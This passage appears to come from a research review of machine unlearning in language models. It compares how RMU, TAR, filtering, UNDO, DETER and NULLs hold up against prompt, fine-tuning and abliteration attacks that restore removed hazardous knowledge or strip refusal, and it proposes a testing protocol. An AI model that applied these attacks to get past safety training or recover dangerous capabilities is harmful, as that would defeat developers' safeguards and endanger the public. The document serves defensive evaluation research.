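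Each attack had to work on any question. An attack on the prompt, for example, had to add the same text to every question, and the researchers developed that text on 64 questions that they left out of the test. This largely addresses the concern that the optimised text might contain the answers.

To compare methods that do different amounts of damage, Che and colleagues calculated

score = [(fall in WMDP accuracy) − (fall in general ability)] / (original WMDP accuracy − 25%).

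The original model scores 0, and a model that performs at chance on WMDP but keeps all its other abilities scores 1. Half of the general ability measure is MT-Bench, which grades written answers, and the rest is two multiple-choice tests. The table shows each method's highest-scoring model, ordered by resistance to tampering. Representation Rerouting makes activations on forbidden text perpendicular to their original direction, and PB&J removes selected directions from the activations.

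| Method | WMDP before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
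| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 | 0.95 |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) did not help RMU in this comparison. The model trained with it showed more of the targeted knowledge than plain RMU before any attack, after the best prompt attack and after the best tampering attack. It ranked sixth of the eight methods on the unlearning score. Sheshadri and colleagues had found the opposite on Zephyr-7B-β, where RMU models trained with LAT scored 4 to 7 points lower on the targeted knowledge after relearning than those trained without it. The gaps are small in both studies, and the new comparison uses one model per method, so it doesn't show that LAT does harm. But any advantage LAT may have was too small or too dependent on the setting to appear with a different model and different attacks.

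TAR resisted tampering best by a wide margin, but it could hardly write a coherent answer, so Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable. Their own TAR models had also received much less training than the original. They were trained for 200 outer steps, each simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning.

The best attack reversed more than 30 percentage points of the effect of every method that preserved general ability. Che and colleagues state that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough, although their list of settings also includes attacks of 25 and 50 steps. In one attack, a single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Such a small update cannot have supplied the answers, and neither can the ten examples that Łucki and colleagues used, so most of what these models needed to answer the questions was still in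 their weights.

The best attack on TAR in this study reached only 36%, but Qi and colleagues had raised a TAR model above 60% with 1,000-step attacks. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning therefore means little unless it includes the length of the attack.

### From one attack to another

If different attacks exploited the same weaknesses, testers could run a few of them and predict the results of the others. Che and colleagues measured how much knowledge each of 11 attacks recovered from each of 65 models, then applied principal component analysis. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation, which suggests that the attacks have a lot in common. Attacks on prompts were especially similar, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering attacks were less correlated with each other and with attacks on prompts.

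Fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of what prompts can do. For each of the 65 models, the researchers took the better result of two kinds of fine-tuning. This result equalled or exceeded the best prompt attack on 64 models. It also equalled or exceeded a confidential attack, developed by the UK AI Security Institute and hidden from most of the team, on 60 models. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues that tamper resistance should therefore be a priority even for companies that keep their weights private.

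The estimate doesn't work in reverse, from prompt attacks to tampering. Representation Rerouting held accuracy to 28% under the best prompt attack, but tampering raised it to 66%. A model can also resist fine-tuning but be vulnerable to something simpler, as the first TAR model was to a change of format. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, since they can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

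The correlations also have limits as predictors. The 65 models were mostly snapshots of the same eight training runs, and all came from one base model. Most tampering attacks only weakly predicted the results of a different test of biological knowledge, also from the UK AI Security Institute.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested whether training against one kind of attack protects a model against another. They ran the experiment at the AI company Reflection, relying on an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Deleting that direction, an attack known as abliteration, makes the model comply.

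"Is Adversarial Training Needed to Remove Knowledge from Neural Networks?" describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about invented film directors. Three models received ordinary refusal training. Three others received a form of adversarial training in which they had to learn to refuse while the refusal direction was deleted from their activations. Abliteration then reduced refusal to zero in the ordinary models, but the adversarially trained models still refused between 88.8% and 99.9% of the questions.

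Adversarial training gave no visible protection against fine-tuning, even though the adversarially trained models resisted the expected attack almost perfectly. Proud and Fram first measured the effect of fine-tuning after 8 steps. By then, refusal had fallen to 20% or less in all six models, which were still coherent. The adversarially trained models may have resisted for a few steps longer than the others, but Proud and Fram took no earlier measurements.

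This experiment tested refusal. All six models were supposed to retain the answers but refuse to give them, so fine-tuning only had to undo the refusal. The result is therefore direct evidence about suppressing knowledge, but it only suggests that training meant to remove knowledge might be just as specific to the attack used in training.

### A stricter criterion

Proud and Fram also set out what a developer would have to show before relying on removal. Let θ be the weights after unlearning, A(B) the attacks that are possible with a budget B, and F a set of question formats. If M_f is the model's score on the forbidden material in format f, unlearning succeeds when

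damage to other abilities ≤ ε

and

max over a in A(B) and f in F of M_f(round(a(θ))) ≤ τ.

The developer will accept at most ε damage and τ remaining knowledge. "Round" means storing the weights at the precision people will use to run the model. Because of the maximum, the unlearning fails if even one combination of attack and format succeeds.

The researchers applied this criterion to public models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless facts and programming skills in place of dangerous ones. None of the methods they tried met the criterion. Most of these methods, such as RMU and NPO, involve no adversary, but any test of adversarial training should check for the same kinds of failure.

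### Facts that a model recognises but won't state

One experiment used two versions of Qwen3-8B that Proud and Fram had trained to refuse geography questions and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusal. Both versions refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, then supplied candidate answers, and the researchers asked the two versions to say yes or no to each. When the right answer was among the candidates, the two versions picked it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the model without this training.

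The models evidently retained most of the facts, but the attack was of little practical use. It succeeded 83.7% of the time across all 159 questions, including those for which the list lacked the right answer. Taking the small model's most common answer would have been right 85.2% of the time, so an attacker who already had the small model would have gained nothing by querying the large one. For dangerous knowledge, it is likewise useful to compare an attack's results with what an attacker could find out without the model under test.

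RMU left a similar gap. When the researchers applied it at a late layer, the right completion came first for only 47% to 60% of the geography facts. But when they ranked the candidates by the probability of "yes", the right one came first every time in all eight runs. All 24 versions of RMU they tried also damaged other abilities beyond the permitted limit.

A third experiment tested a defence meant to mislead attackers about which direction controls refusal. Abliteration still reduced refusal from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1% in the five models that had passed the initial checks. After the attack, these models named the right film director at most 46% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence, but they ranked the right name first among four at least 94% of the time. The comparison between naming and recognising directors is less reliable, because the two measurements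 used different questions and the researchers had kept only attacks that left recognition above 90%.

### Removing a programming skill

Proud and Fram tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl, an older programming language, while keeping its ability to write Python and Bash. The model wrote four programs for each of 33 problems, and they ran the programs to see whether they worked, because a skill has no single answer that a model can be asked to recognise.

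Applying RMU to all 36 layers had little effect at first, but then the share of working programs fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. RepNoise caused a similar fall in a single step and later damaged performance on Bash. A developer who tracks the probability of correct code during training could easily miss such a drop, because the same fall in probability accompanied very different falls in the share of working programs.

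Changing just one layer caused less unintended damage. In all five runs, the researchers found a saved copy of the model that had lost slightly more than half of its Perl ability without exceeding the limits on other damage, though they chose these copies afterwards. Broader changes met the same conditions in at most two of five runs. But training the five single-layer models on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability in each. These models could still write some Perl, so they didn't have to learn the language from the examples.

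When the researchers instead tried to stop training the 36-layer version at the right moment, three of five runs damaged Bash before they had removed enough Perl. After the researchers added Bash to the retain set, all five new runs still damaged Bash before removing enough Perl. Changes small enough to spare related skills were easy to reverse.

### Rounding

Training programs usually store each weight in 32 bits, but developers release most models in bf16, a 16-bit format that can represent fewer values. Saving a model in bf16 rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Near 0.0123, for example, the available values are about 0.000061 apart. If training changes a weight of that size by 0.00001, rounding restores its original value, but a change of 0.0001 survives. In general, rounding erases changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

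Saving a model at 16-bit precision can undo unlearning. In early experiments with gradient ascent and SimNPO, Proud and Fram found that the fall in the probability of Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved models than during training. Saving at this precision can also hide a successful attack. After the gentlest fine-tuning, which used eight examples and a very low learning rate, the 16-bit version lost 82% of the recovered Perl ability (error range 51% to 107%). At learning rates at least ten times higher, it kept almost all of the recovered ability.

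Rounding is therefore no defence, because an attacker can take larger steps or keep the weights in 32 bits. A tester also cannot judge its effect by counting altered weights. In another experiment, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes to eight models, but the number of harmful requests they complied with changed by at most 8 out of 200. The only reliable check is to test the model in the format people will run.

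### A test protocol

Together these failures suggest how to test a claim that adversarial training has removed some knowledge:

1. Before testing, specify what the attacker has: which data, how much computing power, how many attempts and which tools. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes, where one common grade means that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary tools for 15 minutes.
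2. Measure damage to other abilities, including written answers, mathematics, programming, refusal and subjects close to the forbidden one.
3. Use attacks that differ from those in training. If the developer simulated fine-tuning, testers should also change prompts, activations and individual weights. They should fine-tune on related and unrelated material as well as on the forget set.
4. Look for obstacles to training. This means trying learning rates that range from very low to very high, several ways of changing them during the attack, different optimizers and both full fine-tuning and LoRA.
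5. Repeat each attack with different random seeds. Even if five runs all fail, an attack could still have a success rate of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 failures in a row.
6. Ask for the knowledge in several formats, such as lettered options, free answers and yes-or-no questions, at the precision of the released model.
7. Run the same attacks on a never-trained model and on one that is known to be hiding the knowledge.
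8. Report the most successful attack and what it cost, not just the average.

Testers should also design attacks based on how the defence works. Qi and colleagues found their best attack on TAR by plotting the attacker's loss and noticing that it jumped at the start, not by trying settings at random.

If an attack can't recover knowledge from a model that is known to be hiding it, its failure on another model isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone. Proud and Fram stopped testing one method because their attack had restored less than half of what ordinary RMU had suppressed. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) used a never-trained control, comparing image classifiers that had unlearned part of their data with one retrained without that data. The unlearned classifiers recovered their accuracy on the data, while the retrained one stayed at 50%, which is good evidence that the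 unlearned classifiers had kept some knowledge of it.

The control can also show that a rise in recall doesn't prove the facts had survived in the network. Proud and Fram reset the parts of a small model that represent 140 names and words, which cut its recall of related facts to 6%. Copying those parts from another model brought recall back to as much as 82%. But the same copying raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model trained on text without those names, so the copied parts had brought much of the knowledge with them.

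A method called PISCES finds and edits the internal features that represent a concept. Models edited this way resisted recovery better than RMU models, but so did several control models in which Proud and Fram had edited features chosen at random. The resistance may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than from finding the right features.

### What a passed test establishes

The quantity that matters to a developer is the cost of the cheapest attack that works:

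C = min over successful attacks a of cost(a).

Every successful attack sets an upper limit on C. If an attack restores the knowledge for $100, then C is at most $100, and no later result can raise that limit. Failed attacks set a lower limit only for the methods tested. If testers try a set of attacks with a budget of B and all of them fail, recovery by those methods costs more than B, but a different attack might cost much less.

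The gentler attack on TAR by Qi and colleagues used about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, the same as an attack that TAR's developers had reported as a failure. It succeeded because the method was different, without any more computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, pretraining Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations, so the attack used roughly a millionth as many.

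Showing that recovery takes at least a certain amount of fine-tuning would not prove removal, even if the result covered every form of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can fail while the knowledge is still in the weights, as it did in the toy network whose gate passed only positive values. Even if recovery took as much training as teaching a never-trained model the same material, the knowledge might be gone, or it might remain and an obstacle might offset the head start it gives. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that current tests do not certify removal and that none of the methods it reviews makes a language model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

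## Removal without an adversary

Adversarial training isn't necessary for removal if even one method succeeds without it. The best candidates change the weights far more than ordinary unlearning does, and the most thorough of them trains a new network. Other methods act during pretraining, either keeping a model from learning the unwanted material or storing it in parts that a developer can later switch off. Prevention can't remove knowledge that a model already has, but it indicates roughly how much protection perfect removal could offer.

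### Two students with the same outputs

Many unlearning methods are designed to make a model's outputs match those of a model never trained on the data to be removed. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a method fully achieves this. They used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to copy the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

The teacher was an oracle, a model never trained on the knowledge to be removed. In the language experiment, the oracle had about 100 million weights and had learned from a billion tokens of English. The reference model had the same design but had also learned from a billion tokens of Korean. In a second experiment, the reference model learned all four arithmetic operations, while the oracle's training data contained extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

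In each experiment, two students learned to copy the oracle on the forget and retain sets. One started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. The KL divergence between student and oracle fell close to zero in both cases.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and recording the most successful attack. The student that started from the reference model relearned the lost ability quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The two students had behaved almost identically before the attack, so the faster one must have kept something in its weights that helped it relearn.

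The toy network y = g·k gives almost the same output whether the gate g is closed with k intact or both weights are near zero, but it relearns about 25 times as fast when k is intact. A loss that depends only on the output does not push the network from the first state to the second.

Training on outputs alone therefore isn't enough to remove knowledge, even with a perfect target. One way to supplement it is to use an adversary that alters activations or weights during training. The second student's results suggest that training from scratch is another option.

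### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who wants to remove knowledge usually doesn't have a model to copy that was never trained on it. Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning, in a procedure they call unlearn-and-distill. They first suppressed the unwanted ability with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability on forget texts. They then distilled the result into a randomly initialised network of the same design, using unlabelled pretraining data. The teacher's weights may still hold the knowledge, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

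The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. However, a student can learn part of an ability if that part remains in its teacher's outputs. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic experiment. The RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and it answered only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly, compared with 80% for MaxEnt.

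Unlearn-and-distill used no adversary, so its results on these small tasks come close to refuting the claim that removal requires one. However, the tasks were favourable to the method. Korean text is easy to tell from English, whereas dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology. The tests also included only fine-tuning attacks.

Unlearn-and-distill can start from an existing model, but it produces a new one and takes about as much compute as pretraining. This matters less to companies that already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, because they could add an unlearning step beforehand with little extra compute.

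### Partial damage and repair

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it. The student's starting weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

where θ stands for the weights of the unlearned model, N for random values of the kind used to initialise a new network, α for the amount of damage (from 0 to 1), and β for the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 combined with a random value of 0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3, or about 0.22. When α and β are both 1, nothing of the old weights remains. The damaged network then learns to copy the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

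They measured how far UNDO closed the gap between ordinary unlearning and filtering:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the forget set after a relearning attack. More damage gave more robustness but required more repair. In the language experiment, the relationship between robustness and compute was roughly linear, and α = 0.2 already made a noticeable difference. In arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only from about α = 0.55. The strength of the noise mattered much less than α.

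Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. They measured compute in training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, which adds about a third to the computation if teacher and student are the same size. With the teacher included, UNDO used between 80% and 107% as much compute as retraining, so its main advantage over filtering at that setting is that it needs fewer labels.

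Shrinking the weights alone doesn't remove any information. Without noise (β = 0), anyone who knows α can divide every weight by 1 − α and recover the unlearned model. Any removal has to happen during the repair, when training builds new structure from the shrunken weights. But smaller weights can still slow relearning. In the toy network with a closed gate, α = 0.6 without noise reduces k from 1.94 to about 0.77, and relearning then takes 0.85 units of time instead of 0.18. The repair leaves k at 40% of its original value because the output was already zero.

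Lee and colleagues compared UNDO on both tasks with several other methods, including RepNoise and SAM, which trains against small changes to the weights. Most methods seemed to work before an attack. SAM and RepNoise deteriorated substantially as the attacks grew stronger, while UNDO held up against attacks of both 40 and 500 steps and did nearly as well as filtering. UNDO therefore did better without an adversary than SAM did with one, but it needs a sizeable fraction of the compute of a pretraining run, while SAM needs only a short period of fine-tuning.

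The result on WMDP was weaker. Lee and colleagues applied MaxEnt or RMU to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights, and then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise. UNDO slowed relearning on both biology and cybersecurity across seven kinds of attack. But it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since the distillation data was only 0.015% of the size of the original pretraining corpus. The damage was also mild, since every weight kept three quarters of its value. Nobody has yet run a full-strength version on dangerous knowledge, and this experiment gives little evidence of how well it would work.

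### Is distillation a form of filtering?

An unlearned teacher may work much like a filter. In an idealised picture of RMU, the model checks whether a text is about a forbidden subject, produces noise if it is, and otherwise behaves normally. Its student then learns something useful only from texts that pass the check, as if a classifier had removed the rest. If this picture is right, a developer could train a classifier on the same few labelled examples, use it to filter the pretraining data, and skip unlearning.

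A student model trained on a teacher's probabilities can learn a fact even if it has been filtered out of the text. Suppose a filter has removed every sentence that gives the founding year of the World Health Organization but has left a harmless one about when the organization moved into its present headquarters. Just before the year in that sentence, a teacher that retains the founding date may give some probability to 1948, and the student can learn to do the same. Applying unlearning to the teacher first can help, provided that it also suppresses the fact in sentences like this one.

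A student that learns directly from filtered text doesn't have this problem, because it never sees the teacher's probabilities. The objection is mostly about which procedure uses fewer resources. It doesn't support the claim that removal requires an adversary, because neither procedure uses one.

The output-matching experiment also suggests that knowledge from pretraining won't disappear unless training disrupts much of the network. The same weights support many abilities, so a small edit that preserves everything else will probably preserve most of the structure behind the unwanted ability too. The amount of damage required probably depends on the size of the model, the length of its training and the ability in question. Substantial damage would be necessary but not sufficient, because the repair can bring the ability back if the teacher's outputs leak it. A developer would still have to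 attack the repaired model to test whether the ability is gone.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues found support for this view in image classifiers. They chose 500 atypical photographs from CIFAR-10 as the forget set, because a classifier retrained without typical photographs still recognises most of them. Fine-tuning on only the remaining photographs undid several standard unlearning methods, which had barely changed the weights, and many classifiers regained their accuracy on the forgotten photographs.

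Unlearning methods that moved the weights further from their original values, measured as straight-line distance, generally resisted relearning better. A second measure, whether accuracy collapses along the straight path between the original and unlearned weights, predicted resistance less reliably. One method caused a large drop in accuracy along that path while staying relatively close to the original weights, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved further.

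Two methods put the idea into practice:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.

The first method's noise is large over a whole network. In ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, it moves the weights a total distance of roughly 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. SAM's adversary could move the weights by at most 0.01, in language models hundreds of times larger.

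Both methods resisted relearning much better than earlier ones. Siddiqui and colleagues also applied TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks, to classifiers that had already undergone unlearning. TAR added no resistance, while Weight Dist Reg added a lot, except after Weight Distortion, which already resisted well. TAR was designed for language models and may suit image classifiers poorly, but Weight Dist Reg, which uses no adversary, clearly worked better in this experiment.

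Distance can't prove removal, however. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing the network's outputs or the knowledge it contains. A method that rewards distance could in principle make such changes instead of removing knowledge. Comparing the models with classifiers retrained without the photographs gives stronger evidence. The most distant models responded to the attack most like those classifiers.

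These methods work on an existing model and take less compute than retraining. The main experiments used up to 100 passes through the data for unlearning, compared with 300 for the original training, and the new methods did well after one pass. But the methods need the retain data, and the models that resisted best had the lowest accuracy on new photographs. Nobody has shown that a large language model could recover from the same treatment with a comparable amount of compute.

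### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering unwanted material out of the pretraining data avoids the need to remove it from the model later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

Their filter has two stages. The first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a technical word list. More than 91% of the pretraining documents were not flagged and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise the dangerous subject classifies the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove. The whole filter used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. A first stage that takes little compute makes labelling all the pretraining data much more manageable,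 at least for a subject with distinctive vocabulary, though Lee and colleagues consider such labelling often infeasible.

For the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document the list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data. They accepted that this would also remove harmless documents, but the filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

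The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining. Those methods included circuit breaking, another name for Representation Rerouting, alone and combined with latent adversarial training. Adding latent adversarial training improved resistance to some attacks on prompts but made little difference overall. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, citing the computation it requires and the damage it does to other abilities.

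However much dangerous knowledge filtering removes, a model can still use that knowledge when someone supplies it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking offered some protection against this, so the two defences complemented each other. But none of the combinations withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

An attack of 10,000 fine-tuning steps costs little because the models were small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on an H200 processor, or $50. It uses only about 0.06% as much text as pretraining did. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

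If a filtered model of this size can learn the material for $50, then even perfect removal from a similar model wouldn't force an attacker to spend much more. Most of the protection would come from the difficulty of finding the text to train on.

### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the effects of filtering training data last in protein models. These models learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from words, and they can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that either included or excluded viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones.

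Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. The decline on viral sequences grew with model size, mainly because unfiltered models learned more about viruses as they got larger. In the largest models, most of the decline came from retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. The most expensive recovery, for a model with 3 billion weights, took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which would cost $47 to $79. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, that is 0.2% to 0.4% of the pretraining compute. The UK AI Security Institute describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

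Larger models took more compute and data to restore because they had more to catch up on, even though they learned faster from each batch. If this trend continues, filtering could become a greater obstacle in much larger models. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Most viral sequences are also already public, so attackers could easily find the data.

The researchers also fine-tuned a filtered model to predict measured effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the initial gap between its predictions for viral proteins and those of the unfiltered model. The filtered model had never trained on viral sequences, so much of what it gained must have carried over from other proteins. Similar gains from a relearning attack on an unlearned model therefore wouldn't show that the model still contained the knowledge after unlearning.

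A filter can also miss material. Scale, an AI company, reports that despite filtering, harmful knowledge may persist in the inner layers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, and that common techniques can recover it. Some of this knowledge may come from sequences the filter missed and some from similarities between filtered and unfiltered organisms. So a filtered model isn't necessarily a perfect example of a network without the knowledge.

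### Gradient ascent during pretraining

A model trained on filtered text can still learn about an unwanted subject from documents the filter missed. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), most of the training is ordinary pretraining on filtered text, but after every 50 steps the model takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents about the subject. The procedure involves no adversary because it doesn't search for attacks.

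Their experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the 20% of the training text that a classifier judged most medical and used the most medical quarter of that text for gradient ascent. An attacker then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took. Token filtering removes individual medical words instead of whole documents. They applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

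| Weights | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning took about 20 times as much text after DETER as after filtering alone. The loss on general text was almost the same as for an unfiltered model. Performance on biology dropped more, because biology overlaps with medicine, but only slightly more than it did with filtering alone.

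Gradient ascent is a simple method that often ruins a model when a developer applies it after pretraining, but during pretraining, ordinary training steps can continually repair the damage it does elsewhere. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six gentler or more precisely targeted losses and found that it gave the best balance between resistance and general performance.

Removal also depended on whether ordinary training and gradient ascent shared the running averages of past gradients that set the size and direction of each step. In a model with 224 million weights, the loss on medical text before the attack rose by 25.2 nats when they shared averages and by 8.1 when each had its own. Yet the model with shared averages was easier to restore. Restoring it took 2.5 times as much training as restoring a model trained on filtered data, compared with 3.4 times for the model with separate averages.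 Almost all of its additional loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack, so a very poor score on a forbidden subject can reflect damage that a little training reverses.

Lack of knowledge alone can hardly explain DETER's advantage over filtering. A filtered model approximates one that never learned medicine, so even slower relearning suggests obstruction. Part of the gap may exist because the document filter missed some medical passages and gradient ascent then counteracted their effect. But token filtering, which removes them more thoroughly, only doubled the training needed to relearn medicine in the largest model. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because DETER's weights are a poor starting point for learning medicine. If so, DETER is evidence that obstruction doesn't require an adversary either.

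Even the strongest resistance was small in absolute terms. Restoring the largest model took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack until it had used 0.08% of that number, and by then the model's advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared. An attack on a real system would also differ, since these models were small and the researchers defined success by how well the models predicted PubMed articles.

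The extra steps lengthen training by only about 2%, but a developer has to add them during pretraining, though not necessarily from the beginning. In models with up to 521 million weights, starting after 60% of pretraining made the removed knowledge harder to relearn than starting at the beginning did, although in the largest of these models it did more harm to knowledge of biology. A developer with an unfinished model could therefore still use the method, but the experiments don't show whether it would work on a finished one.

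### Knowledge in separable parts

A developer who can't decide in advance what to leave out could train on everything and keep what the network learns from different sources in separate parts of it. Maiwald and colleagues point out that, unlike filtering, this approach can produce two models from a single training run, one with a dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

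Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, built models called NULLs that can keep millions of sources apart. Each layer contains shared neurons, which are active on every text, and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source activates its own fixed set of sinks, which a random number generator derives from the source's name. In the main experiment, a model with a billion weights learned from about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each counted as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100.

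The separation arises without anyone specifying which facts belong in the sinks, because the shared neurons receive updates from every article, and these updates interfere with anything learned from only one. An article's sinks are active on only 1.25% of other articles, so they learn the facts specific to that article first. Once they predict those facts well, storing them in the shared neurons too would barely reduce the training loss. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

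To unlearn an article, the developer replaces its selection of sinks with that of the most similar article. In the tests, the model then lost most facts that appeared only in the unlearned article but kept facts that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

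Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as a single source. With the books' sinks off, the model reproduced their text no more readily than a model never trained on them, even when an automated search looked for prompts to elicit it. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on part of the books and tested them on another part. The two models learned at nearly the same rate, while ordinary fine-tuning undid NPO within 10 steps. NULLs matched a standard model on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% compared with 55.5%.

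These results are some of the closest matches to a model never trained on the removed data in any of the experiments, and they required no adversary. However, the developer has to define the sources before pretraining and can't add the structure to an existing model. If a dangerous fact appears in many sources, the shared neurons will learn it, and by design, switching off one source won't remove it. To make it removable, a developer would have to group all the relevant documents into one source, which again requires a good classifier.

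If a developer switches sinks off without deleting them, the knowledge stays in the weights. Switching them off may be enough for a model on a company's servers, but anyone who has the weights and knows how the model selects its sinks could switch them on again. The relearning test kept the books' sinks off, so it didn't cover this attack.

Permanently setting the sinks to zero would prevent it, but the articles share a pool of neurons, so deleting one article's 100 sinks removes an average of 1.25% of the neurons available to every other article. After 55 deletions, about half the pool would be gone. Larger pools or fewer, broader sources would reduce the problem. Permanent deletion could work well for a small number of dangerous subjects known in advance, but Ghosal and colleagues tested only models whose sinks were switched off.
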